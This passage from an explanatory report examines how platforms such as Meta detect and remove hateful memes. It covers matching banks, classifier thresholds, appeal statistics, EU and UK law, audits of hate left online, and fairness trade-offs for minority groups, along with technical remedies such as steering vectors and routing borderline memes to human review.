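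An exception for members of the group would be easy to abuse, since anyone can write "as a deaf person". Members can also hurt one another. Dorn and colleagues' annotators still judged about one post in seven harmful when they assumed a member had written it, mostly because the writer was using the slur against somebody else. People the Board consulted about the Arabic post warned that some listeners will still hear a reclaimed word as an insult, whatever the speaker means.

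A joke can do harm outside a group even if everyone in the group finds it funny. Sharshar and colleagues cite psychological research that found jokes disparaging a group can make people more tolerant of discrimination against it. If that also holds for a minority's own jokes once outsiders share them, the deaf woman's meme may do harm she never intended. This possible harm is a good reason to act against the hostile account that reposts the meme, but a weak reason to remove it from her friends' chat.

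A platform can at least ask people what they meant instead of guessing who they are. After the "Two buttons" case, Meta began letting users add context when they appeal, as it explains in *Adding Context to User Appeals*. The Board considers its recommendation only partly carried out, because Meta hasn't told it which countries and languages have the feature. A hostile user can lie in an appeal, and an honest explanation helps only if the reviewer takes it into account. The Arabic account had explained its post in the caption, but three moderators still judged it to be hate speech.

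## How do platforms turn a score into a decision?

Many memes are copies of pictures a platform has already reviewed, so it doesn't have to judge them again. Software finds these copies automatically, and a classifier scores the rest. Depending on the score, the platform may remove a meme, show it to fewer people, send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone. Users can report hate that the software missed and appeal removals.

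### From upload to appeal

Facebook typically removes exact or nearly exact copies of images that have already broken its rules, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). For other posts, AI either does nothing, removes the post or demotes it so that fewer people see it. The AI also picks out posts for human review.

Suppose a platform automatically removes memes that score above 0.95 and considers those between 0.6 and 0.95 for human review. Reviewers won't be able to check them all, so the platform has to decide which ones they check first. Meta ranks posts by how severe the violation would be, how widely they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. A meme with a 60% chance of being hateful that will reach 100,000 people is more urgent than one with a 90% chance that will reach 50. This ranking is why the photograph of the wampum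 belt reached a reviewer despite the hate speech classifier's low confidence.

Some of Meta's reviewers have a tool that highlights slurs and explains what they mean. This helps a reviewer who doesn't know the word, but it could also draw attention to the word and away from how the poster is using it.

Before Meta launches a new classifier, it runs the classifier on current posts without acting on its decisions, and has people check the results. After launch, it monitors how often users appeal and win. The table shows what happened to ordinary Facebook posts (not adverts or sales listings) in the EU in the first half of 2025.

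| | Hateful conduct | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 923,388 | 23,800,120 |
| Share removed automatically | 49% | 81% |
| Appeals against removal | 197,216 | 2,253,559 |
| Posts restored after appeal | 22,804 | 786,034 |
| Restored posts as a share of appeals | 12% | 35% |

Some of the appeals concern earlier removals, so the last row is approximate. The share of restored posts may be low because Meta's removals for hateful conduct are more accurate than its other removals. It may also be low because the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake, as happened with the wampum belt.

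Appeals against demotion for hateful conduct succeeded much more often. Meta demoted about 48,000 posts, nearly all automatically, and lifted the demotion in 46% of the 9,516 appeals. Demotion is milder than removal, but it can still keep a minority's jokes from reaching much of their audience.

### How one wrong entry removes many posts

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground, with the words "Baton and Kick". Meta removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in one of the company's Media Matching Service banks, which store image fingerprints.

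A reviewer had wrongly decided that the cartoon broke the rules, and the software then applied that decision to every copy it found. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case, so the successful appeals did not prevent further removals.

Matching keeps removing the same picture until somebody deletes its entry from the bank. A classifier can also repeat a mistake, but a small change to its threshold may correct some of the errors. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in 2023, explains that some banks check only new uploads while others also scan existing posts, which is probably how Meta found such an old post.

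The cartoon criticised the police and expressed no hatred of a minority, but Meta also has banks for hate speech. For memes, even a correct entry can cause wrongful removals. If a reviewer removes the joke about deaf people in the dark from a hostile account and adds it to a bank, the software will also remove the deaf woman's post. A user who shares a hateful meme to condemn it can lose the post in the same way.

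Meta can put a harmless image in an "ignore" bank, which protects later copies from removal. That works for the police cartoon, but for the joke about deaf people it would also protect the hostile copies. Some of its teams also use an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry that triggers removals once a few appeals have succeeded, if the success rate is high enough. This would have stopped the removals of the cartoon early. It gives less protection to people who don't appeal, perhaps because they don't expect anyone to listen.

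The Board asked Meta to publish how often each policy's banks contain wrong entries. Meta declined, arguing that matching is only one part of a larger system and that separate figures could confuse people. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether matching is less accurate for hate speech than for other content, such as terrorist propaganda.

### Meta's retreat from automatic detection

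In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would stop scanning for every kind of violation and focus its filters on illegal and severe content. For lesser violations, Meta would wait for a user to report the post. It would also require much more confidence before removing anything. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* quotes him as calling this a trade-off in which "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent people's posts.

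According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and said it had halved the number of mistakes in the United States by the end of March.

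A company can halve its mistaken removals just by removing half as many posts. Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The narrower hate speech rules that Meta introduced that quarter probably explain part of the drop.

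The rule change also makes it harder to interpret Meta's finding that most kinds of violating content did not become more common. Meta counts only content that breaks its current rules, so once it allowed users to call gay people mentally ill, such posts no longer counted as violations, however many people saw them.

Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of wrongful removals because it doesn't improve just because a company removes less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the middle of 2026. Meta estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, so these figures suggest some improvement. Meta also says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of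 all content, but that figure is low mainly because the total includes billions of posts that nobody would think of removing.

These figures are averages over every kind of violation, and they don't show how often Meta wrongly removes posts about hate or posts by members of a particular minority. They also don't count the hate that Meta misses.

Relying on user reports shifts much of the work to the people under attack. A hateful meme may never be reported if everyone in the group where it's posted enjoys it, while hostile users can report a minority's posts in large numbers, as they did with the Arabic account about queer life. Reports also often achieve little. In January and February 2026, the Anti-Defamation League reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram that it considered hateful or extremist, and Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. The League chose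 the items, so Meta may have disagreed that some of them broke its rules, but a few borderline cases wouldn't explain such a low figure.

### Language models in place of reviewers

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would use advanced AI systems for more of its moderation and rely less on outside firms that supply human reviewers. Meta (2026) says the systems can work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and adapt to slang, code words and small subcultures. If so, they could help with the memes that older classifiers misclassify.

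But none of the early tests it lists concerns hate. The systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The other examples involve celebrity impersonation, a hijacked account and a fake online shop. Whether a joke attacks a minority often has no definite answer, unlike whether an account belongs to a celebrity.

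By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests at Meta, and the company aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, takes these figures from the *Financial Times*.

Several errors in autumn 2026 drew attention to Meta's automation. On 17 October Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained that Meta had restricted his posts and that its automatic translation had turned "future prisoner", a taunt aimed at his opponent, into "future president". Meta blamed technical errors. These cases concern accounts, reach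 and translation, so they provide little evidence about how the new models judge hateful memes.

Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November that the company's moderation AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts that it shouldn't, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). They also said that affected users now find it harder to reach anyone who can help. The *Guardian* article, quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), describes "skeleton teams" that had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

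These employees have inside knowledge of the system, but they are unnamed and gave no error rates. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The increase could be partly because more people now know where to report a takedown.

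Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta attributed five wrongful bans raised by the *New York Times* to its older tools. Meta also said that users can appeal, and that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. It had already used these figures in July.

If Meta's figures are right, the new systems are better than its reviewers overall. They could still be worse at judging hate. Suppose reviewers and an AI system each judge the same 10,000 posts, most of them possible scams:

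| | Posts | Reviewers' mistakes | AI's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible scams | 9,000 | 900 | 720 |
| Possible hate | 1,000 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 |

In this invented example, the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes in total but 50% more on hate. In the same way, an improvement for straight white Americans could hide a decline for Dalits or drag queens. In its statement, Meta doesn't give a breakdown by type of content, language or group, or explain how it decided which verdicts were mistakes, although even trained annotators disagree about many hateful memes.

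The share of automatically removed posts that are later restored can vary widely between languages. In the first half of 2025, before the new systems, Meta later restored 10.7% of the English-language Facebook posts that it had removed automatically in the EU. The figure was 5.9% for Slovenian, 23.1% for Italian and 24.7% for Maltese. These rates cover all kinds of violation, and Meta warns that some restored posts had not been removed by mistake, while some mistaken removals are never reversed. A language may also have a low rate because few of its speakers appeal.

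TikTok reports its accuracy as an average too. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, it removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically, and says 97.6% of the automatic decisions were accurate. The remaining 2.4% would be about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months. The removals include adverts, product listings and comments, so these figures are of very little use for judging accuracy on hateful memes.

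### How much hate stays online?

Companies' figures mostly describe what they removed. Researchers need a random sample of posts to find out what companies leave up, but platforms rarely provide one. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) used all 375 million public tweets from 21 September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter.

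In samples totalling 540,000 tweets, mainly in eight languages, three trained native speakers judged each tweet by Twitter's rules on hateful conduct. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or roughly 225,000 original tweets a day across the eight languages.

Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter may not have removed all the others, since users also delete their own tweets. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. Scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than comparable neutral tweets, while for hateful tweets the difference was at most 2.8 points. Twitter could evidently remove unwanted content in bulk, but it removed hateful tweets much less often than scams.

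Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and hateful tweets with many likes and replies were, if anything, less likely to disappear than those with few. Because hateful tweets are rare, the study could have missed modest differences. It also misses anything Twitter removed within ten minutes of posting, before the tweets were collected. If a filter caught the most obvious hate immediately, Twitter's record would be somewhat better than these figures suggest.

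Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether AI could do better, using the best conventional classifier for each language and GPT-5.1 with no training for the task. None of them could find most of the hate without flagging many harmless tweets. The most common mistake was flagging tweets that were rude but attacked no protected group. The classifiers also flagged tweets that quoted hate.

The models that gave scores were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. In 100,000 tweets, that means about 145 of the 290 hateful ones would be among the top 3,200. If a platform deleted all 3,200, about 95% of the deletions would be mistakes. But reviewers who read only those 3,200 would find half of the hateful tweets with about 3% of the work of reading all 100,000. GPT-5.1 gave only a yes or no, so the researchers could not use it to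 rank tweets.

The researchers simulated such a system, which ranked tweets by hate score and early popularity and gave moderators the top ones first. With the number of moderators the company had reported, it prevented only 24.5% of the likes, replies and shares that hateful tweets would have received. About 1,000 moderators were enough for good results in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many.

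Preventing 80% of this engagement in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, or about $400 million a year based on its 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. English alone would cost about 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million. Tonneau and colleagues call this affordable and conclude that platforms' spending choices, rather than technical limits, keep hate online.

The ranking results support much of that conclusion, but $400 million a year would have been a serious expense for a company that was losing money. The simulation also measures only how much hate the reviewers would stop, not how many jokes and reclaimed slurs they would remove by mistake. To limit such mistakes, the researchers recommend clear guidelines and several independent reviews of each post.

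The audit treats tweets as text, so its figures may not apply to memes. It would probably count a tweet with a harmless message and a hateful picture as harmless, and so may underestimate the amount of hate. Ranking may also work less well for memes, because a joke and an attack can share the same picture and most of the caption. But many memes are copies, and matching can apply one human decision to thousands of them. This would lower the cost of review, but also repeat every wrong decision.

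### What the law requires

European and British hate speech laws cover a narrower range of content than platforms ban. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) describes illegal hate speech as public incitement to violence or hatred. A meme that calls disabled people stupid may break Facebook's rules without breaking the law.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let anyone report content as illegal (Article 16) and to give priority to reports from approved expert organisations (Article 22). Meta first checks a reported post against its own rules. If the post complies with them but appears to break a country's law, Meta may block it in that country only. The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services spread illegal content or harm freedom of expression.

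Under a code of conduct linked to the act, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and others promise to review at least half of the reports from designated monitoring groups within 24 hours. The five platforms that received such reports in the first test, in late 2025, kept the promise. The promise doesn't extend to removing the reported posts, and all the platforms except X disputed a significant share of the reports or classified them as errors.

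The act also protects people whose posts a platform removes or demotes. Article 17 requires the platform to give them specific reasons and to tell them if it used automation. Article 20 lets them appeal for free and bars the platform from deciding the appeal by automated means alone. This limits how far Meta can legally replace people with language models in the EU.

Users who lose their appeal can go to an independent body under Article 21. One of these is Appeals Centre Europe, which checks whether platforms have followed their own rules. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the year to March 2026 it reviewed 1,433 cases in which a platform had left up reported hate, and disagreed with the platform in 1,006 of them (70%). It also reviewed 77 cases in which a platform had removed a post as hateful, and disagreed in 35 (45%). Users chose to bring these disputes, so the rates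 don't apply to moderation as a whole.

The centre has more difficulty helping people whose posts have been removed. It can view a post that is still online by following the link, but it needs the platform to supply a removed one. In about two-thirds of its decisions on removals of all kinds, the platform never supplied the post. The centre then rules for the user by default, without judging the content. Its rulings aren't binding, and it knows of only a "handful of cases" in which platforms followed its decisions to remove harmful content, RTÉ reports.

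In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including material that unlawfully stirs up racial or religious hatred, and to remove this content quickly once they know about it. They must also let users complain about wrongful removals and consider freedom of expression. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

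Tonneau and colleagues argue that fines of this size make it rational for platforms to pay for moderation, but that depends on how likely a fine is. If moderating English tweets costs 1.3% of revenue, a company concerned only with money will pay for it only if the yearly risk of the maximum fine without moderation is at least 13%. In 2022, Germany had a law with fines of up to €50 million, yet hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million for breaking transparency rules rather than for leaving hate online.

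## What does catching more hate cost, and can the cost be reduced?

A platform that lowers its threshold for flagging memes catches more hate but also flags more harmless memes. The number of harmless memes flagged for each extra hateful one caught rises quickly. In an invented example, users post 1,000,000 memes, 1% of them hateful. Lowering the threshold raises the share of hateful memes the classifier catches from 50% to 80%, and the share of harmless memes it wrongly flags from 0.5% to 5%.

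| Threshold | Hateful memes caught (of 10,000) | Harmless memes flagged (of 990,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| Strict | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50% |

At the strict threshold, the platform makes about one wrongful flag for each hateful meme it catches. The loose threshold catches another 3,000 hateful memes but adds 44,550 wrongful flags, or about 15 for each additional hateful meme caught.

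Moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, because every meme keeps the same score. A better model, or more information about each meme, can reduce both by moving the scores of hateful and harmless memes further apart. A model that caught 65% of the hateful memes and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the rest would catch 6,500 and wrongly flag only 2,970.

### Who bears the errors?

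Suppose that 20,000 of the harmless memes mention a minority, and that the strict threshold wrongly flags 3% of them, or 600. These memes are 2% of the harmless ones but receive 12% of the wrongful flags. The rate for other harmless memes is about 0.45%, so harmless memes that mention the minority are nearly seven times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

Removing the gap completely would lower the overall false positive rate from 0.50% to 0.45%, so a company that watches only that rate has little reason to do it.

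The classifier can also fail to protect the same minority from hate. If 2,000 of the hateful memes attack the group and the classifier misses half, 1,000 attacks stay online while 600 harmless memes that name the group get flagged. Lowering the threshold for flagging would catch more of the attacks but also flag more of the harmless memes that members of the group post themselves.

Giving a model more information can improve its overall results and still only trade one kind of error for another within a group. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (Ahmed, Vidgen and Hale, 2021) compared two models that classified Twitter users, rather than memes, as hateful or normal. One used people's tweets and profiles, and the other also learned from a network of who had retweeted whom. The network model caught 76.8% of the hateful users, up from 75.7%, and wrongly flagged 492 normal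 users instead of 686.

Among the 136 African-American users in the test, wrongful flags fell from 26 to none, or from 20.3% to 0%. But annotators had labelled eight of the 136 as hateful, and the reported accuracies imply that the first model caught all eight and the network model caught none, so the network model seems to have flagged no one in the group. These misses may be less serious than they appear, because the researchers judged that half of the group's misses came from annotators' mistakes.

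The network also led the model to flag some normal users because of their connections. More than half of the normal users it wrongly flagged were connected to hateful accounts, compared with 3% of those it correctly cleared. Someone who shares bigoted posts to mock them could easily be wrongly flagged.

### Should each group have its own threshold?

A platform could set a higher threshold for memes that name an over-flagged group. Whether this is fair depends partly on what the scores mean.

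Let $c$ be the harm of a wrongful flag and $m$ the harm of a missed hateful meme. If a meme has probability $r$ of being hateful, flagging it does an average harm of $(1-r)c$, and leaving it alone does an average harm of $rm$. Flagging does less harm when

$$r > \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

If a wrongful flag and a miss are equally bad, the best threshold for flagging a meme is 0.5. If a wrongful flag is four times as bad, it is 0.8. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that the best threshold is the same for every group if the scores are calibrated for each group, meaning that, for example, 60% of a group's memes with a score of 0.6 really are hateful.

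Equal thresholds can still produce very unequal error rates. In this invented example, the scores are calibrated for both groups and the threshold is 0.5:

| Memes that name | Score 0.6 | Score 0.1 | Harmless memes flagged | Hateful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minority | 400 (240 hateful) | 600 (60 hateful) | 160 of 700 (23%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| The majority | 100 (60 hateful) | 900 (90 hateful) | 40 of 850 (5%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |

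The classifier wrongly flags more of the memes that name the minority because more of them resemble attacks. To bring the rate of wrongful flags for these memes down to the majority's, the platform could flag only about a fifth of the 400 memes that score 0.6. It would then wrongly flag 33 memes instead of 160, which would leave the minority freer to joke. But the minority would lose most of its protection, because the platform would catch only about 49 of the 300 hateful memes instead of 240.

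There is still a good argument for equal error rates. A Muslim who posts a harmless joke runs a higher risk of losing it because other people attack Muslims, which is hardly her fault. Ahmed and colleagues judged fairness by false positive rates for a similar reason, since wrongful flags penalise the people whom the classifier should protect. If a platform insists on equal rates, separate thresholds are the most accurate way to achieve them, according to *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022). *Transparency Tools for Fairness in AI (Luskin)* (2020) describes a softer version, in which a program searches for the thresholds that maximise

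$$\text{accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{gap in error rates}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ accepts more mistakes overall in return for a smaller gap.

Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), researchers at Facebook, argue in *Fairness On The Ground* against imposing equal error rates as a general rule. They cite research on lending in which equalising an error rate between races would predictably lower some Black borrowers' credit scores. They prefer to decide openly how much each mistake matters and then check whether the system follows that decision for every group. Their test measures what share of posts scoring right at the threshold break the rules. If the share is 60% for posts about the majority but 30% for posts about a minority, the system is acting on weaker evidence against the minority.

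A gap in false positive rates can arise in two situations, and this test distinguishes them. In the first, the classifier has learned to treat "Muslim" as evidence of hate, so it scores harmless captions too high. Raising the threshold for memes with that word then corrects a measurement error, although repairing the scores would be better. In the second, the scores are already calibrated, and a separate threshold only moves harm from people who post harmless memes to people whom hateful memes attack, who are often the same people.

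In 2020, Facebook began treating attacks on different groups differently. Its earlier system gave "white people are stupid" the same numerical rating as antisemitic or racist slurs, according to The Independent. The Star's *Facebook changing ‘race-blind’ hate speech policy* (2020) reports that the system had also removed innocuous comments by people of colour. Civil rights groups had pressed for changes and organised an advertising boycott that summer, according to Fox Business' *Facebook ditches racially neutral approach to policing hate speech*.

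Facebook then gave priority to slurs against groups such as Black people, Muslims and Jews, and stopped automatically filtering insults aimed broadly at white people, men or Americans. A spokeswoman said hate against under-represented groups "can be the most harmful", according to NDTV. Facebook still counted the other insults as hate speech but deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day.

This policy in effect assigns a larger $m$ to hate against vulnerable groups, which is a reasonable judgement about harm. But a larger $m$ calls for a lower threshold, which means flagging more harmless posts that name those groups. The news reports give no error rates, so they can't show whether this happened.

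### Adding harmless examples

The most direct remedy for a misleading word or picture is to train the classifier on more harmless examples that contain it. Bakalar and colleagues report that researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit, improved a comment classifier by adding neutral phrases with words such as "gay" and "muslim" to its training data. Yee and colleagues tried a similar repair on Twitter's model, and results improved for some words but worsened for others.

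In *Labels or Input?*, Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee (2025) created 2,479 harmless counterparts to memes from the Hateful Memes dataset that a language model had judged hateful only because of their captions. One model described the picture, another wrote a neutral caption to suit it, and an image generator produced a new meme with a similar picture. A classifier trained on similar pictures with both hateful and neutral captions should be less likely to treat the picture itself as a sign of hate.

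The gains were small. For Qwen2-VL, the best of the ten models, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 71.9%, and F1 (here an average weighted by the size of each class) rose from 0.696 to 0.713. The uncertainty in each figure is about as large as the gain. F1 rose for nine of the ten models, but the three that used only text lost accuracy. The extended training set was about 16% larger, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra memes.

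Singh and colleagues describe the method as a way to reduce bias, but they report accuracy and F1 only for all memes together, so readers can't tell whether the models wrongly flagged fewer memes about Muslims or disabled people. A neutral caption may also leave out the group's name, in which case the new meme doesn't teach the model that the name is harmless.

The generated memes had flaws too. People checked 200 of them and found that 7 had no caption. In another case, the original showed a person with a disability, but the new picture didn't. The model needs examples of harmless memes with disabled people in them, and this kind of error removes them.

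Engineers can also train a model to give similar scores to sentences that differ only in the group they name. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports a trade-off between this consistency and accuracy on two text datasets. Swapping group names carelessly can add nonsensical sentences to the training data, because groups aren't interchangeable in every sentence.

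### Correcting for suspicious words

Another remedy finds the words and objects that sway a model and reduces their influence. Balducci and colleagues did this for misogynous memes, using a score that Rizzi and colleagues had developed:

$$S(e) = \frac{1}{|M_e|}\sum_{m \in M_e}\Big[P(\text{misogynous} \mid T_m) - P(\text{misogynous} \mid T_m \text{ without } e)\Big]$$

Here $e$ is a word or object, $M_e$ is the set of memes that contain it, and $T_m$ is everything the program listed in meme $m$. "Dishwasher" scored 0.38, which means removing it lowered the estimated probability of misogyny by an average of 38 percentage points. A woman in the picture scored only 0.11, and a cat scored −0.26.

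Balducci and colleagues then tried two kinds of correction. The first replaces suspicious words with a placeholder during training. But they masked "dishwasher" only in misogynous memes, so the word remained only in harmless ones. A model could learn from this that "dishwasher" indicates a harmless meme.

The second correction leaves the trained model alone and shrinks its misogyny score whenever a suspicious element appears. Suppose the model gives 0.55 to "misogynous" and 0.45 to "not misogynous". If the correction multiplies the first number by 0.79, it falls to 0.43 and the label changes. The researchers tried one multiplier for all suspicious elements and a separate one for each. They measured AUROC on the ordinary MAMI test and on a special collection of memes chosen to mislead biased models:

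| Correction | Ordinary test | Special collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.779 | 0.799 |
| Masking during training | 0.765 | 0.819 |
| One multiplier | 0.773 | 0.815 |
| Separate multipliers | 0.772 | 0.810 |

Each correction slightly improved results on the special collection and slightly worsened them on the ordinary test. The collection also favours the corrections, because the researchers chose its memes using the same list of suspicious elements as the corrections. It may not be very difficult either, since the uncorrected model did better on it than on the ordinary test. But for models that used only the picture, both versions of the multiplier slightly worsened results on the special collection.

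*Unintended Bias Detection and Mitigation in Misogynous Memes* (Kumari, Sinha and Ekbal, 2024) tried instead to improve how the model interprets the scene. The system lists relations between the people and objects in the picture and gives more weight to those that match the caption. Training also makes the internal representations of memes with the same label more similar, so that a single word has less influence on the classification.

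To measure bias, they compared the false positive rate for memes with each identity term $t$ with the overall rate and added up the differences:

$$\text{FPRED} = \sum_t |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

They did the same for misses. Compared with their baseline, the sum for false positives fell from 11.78 to 6.98, the sum for misses fell from 7.89 to 3.63, and macro-F1 rose from 0.714 to 0.796. The baseline figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table, but both sums fall either way. This is better evidence than a rise in accuracy alone, because the sums measure both kinds of error for individual words.

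Their third measure, which they call equality of odds, is misleading because it is the difference between the two sums. A model with large gaps of both kinds would get a perfect score if the gaps were equal. Kumari and colleagues also found that their system sometimes overcompensated and labelled misogynous memes harmless.

### Steering a model from inside

Bhaskar and colleagues developed their own repair for the models that did so badly on FBHM, their test of the same jokes about ten groups. A vision-language model processes a meme in many layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The repair adds a fixed list, called a steering vector, at every layer:

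$$h'_l = h_l + c\,\alpha_l v_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the original list at layer $l$, $v_l$ is the steering vector, $\alpha_l$ is a learned strength for that layer, and $c$ is an overall strength that the researchers choose after training. The rest of the model does not change.

Bhaskar and colleagues learned the vectors from 500 memes, ten versions each of 50 base memes. Training rewards the steered model for giving the right label and for imitating the answers the unsteered model gives with 32 labelled examples in its prompt. The method adjusts only about 131,000 numbers, compared with 29 million for the standard method of light retraining. With the same 500 memes, the standard method raised Qwen3-VL's macro-F1 only from 0.460 to 0.466.

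Steering raised it to 0.728, but the results for other models were weaker. The error rates in the table are calculated from accuracy and macro-F1.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Hateful memes flagged | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.460 → 0.728 | 71% → 83% | 78% → 38% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.415 → 0.581 | 97% → 74% | 98% → 58% |
| InternVL-3.5 8B | 0.468 → 0.525 | 75% → 98% | 80% → 86% |

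Steering Qwen3-VL reduced both missed hate and false flags, which changing the threshold could not have done. Steering stopped Pixtral from flagging nearly everything, but it also made the model miss more hate. With steering, InternVL caught almost all the hateful memes, and its macro-F1 rose even though it flagged more of the harmless ones.

Much of Qwen3-VL's gain probably came from the similarity between the training and test memes. The two sets shared no base memes, but the same researchers made both, following the same 25 patterns. The vectors made little difference on memes from other sources. Macro-F1 rose from 0.683 to 0.698 on Hateful Memes and fell from 0.786 to 0.774 on MAMI, even though the researchers chose $c$ separately for each dataset.

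Steering only partly reduced wrongful flags on counterspeech, the errors Bhaskar and colleagues consider most important for fairness. Even after steering, Qwen3-VL flagged more than a third of the harmless memes. The method also needs access to a model's internal calculations, so a platform that rents a closed model can't use it. The researchers recommend steered models only as an aid to human moderators.

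### Giving the model the rules

A platform can write its policy into the prompt, which takes little effort and no training. *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models with a definition of hate in the prompt beat several trained systems. Singh and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the kind of answer the model is asked to give. Describing kinds of hate in the prompt slightly lowered the F1 of InternVL2, a small model, from 0.545 to 0.531 when it answered yes or no, but raised it from 0.600 to 0.647 when it rated hatefulness from 0 to 9.

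A moderation policy is harder to apply than a definition because its rules affect one another. For example, a ban on slurs has an exception for people who use them about themselves, but only if the intention is clear. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply such interacting rules. They split real platform policies into 93 small rules and recorded 92 relations between them, such as one rule overriding another. They also collected 2,166 image-text pairs. The rules cover nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury, but not hate speech.

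Ten models did four tasks, and two trained people did the same tasks on a sample:

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that apply | 0.693 | 0.912 |
| Work out how the rules relate | 0.648 | 0.867 |
| Tell whether the evidence is enough to decide | 0.645 | 0.889 |
| Decide once the missing context is known | 0.671 | 0.915 |

LLaVAGuard, a model built for safety, had the highest macro-F1 of any model for spotting forbidden content, but its macro-F1 was 0 for recognising when one rule overrides another. A model like that could detect a slur reliably and still fail to recognise an exception to the rule against it.

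Every prompt included the policy text, and for the third task Lu and colleagues also tried listing the small rules and how they relate to each other. The effect on macro-F1 ranged from a loss of 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 to a gain of 5.5 points for InternVL3.5. Asking models to reason step by step helped even less.

The third task matters most for minority humour. Nobody can tell from the picture and caption alone whether the joke about deaf people in the dark is friendly, so a good moderator would ask for more information. In about a fifth of the cases in *RuleSafe-VL*, the image and text together were not enough to decide. GPT-5.4 identified these cases only 11% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 only 7%. Newer models may do better, and hate speech rules may be easier or harder than rules about nudity. But a platform shouldn't assume that a model with a good policy in its prompt will identify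 the cases that need more information.

### Sending uncertain memes to people

In the opening example, the platform could automatically remove memes above the strict threshold and send those between the two thresholds to human reviewers. The reviewers would receive 47,550 memes, 3,000 of them hateful. If they judged 90% of each kind correctly, they would catch 2,700 hateful memes and wrongly remove 4,455 harmless ones.

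| Method | Hateful memes caught | Harmless memes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold alone | 8,000 | 49,500 |
| Strict threshold alone | 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Strict threshold plus review | 7,700 | 9,405 |

Human review keeps nearly all the benefit of the loose threshold with less than a fifth of the wrongful removals. Yet among the memes that people review, wrongful removals still outnumber correct ones, because so few of those memes are hateful. If three people judged each meme and the majority decided, they would catch 2,916 hateful memes and wrongly remove only about 1,250 others, provided their mistakes were independent. But reviewers often make the same mistakes, as two did about the wampum belt.

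The number of posts that reviewers must read rises steeply as a platform tries to catch the last of the hate. *NaijaHate* (2024) estimates that reviewers of Nigerian tweets would find 60% of the hate by reading the 1% that a classifier ranked highest, but only 76% by reading the top 10%. *HateDay* (2024), which tested public classifiers on tweets from several languages and countries, estimates that catching over 80% of the hate would mean reading at least a tenth of all tweets.

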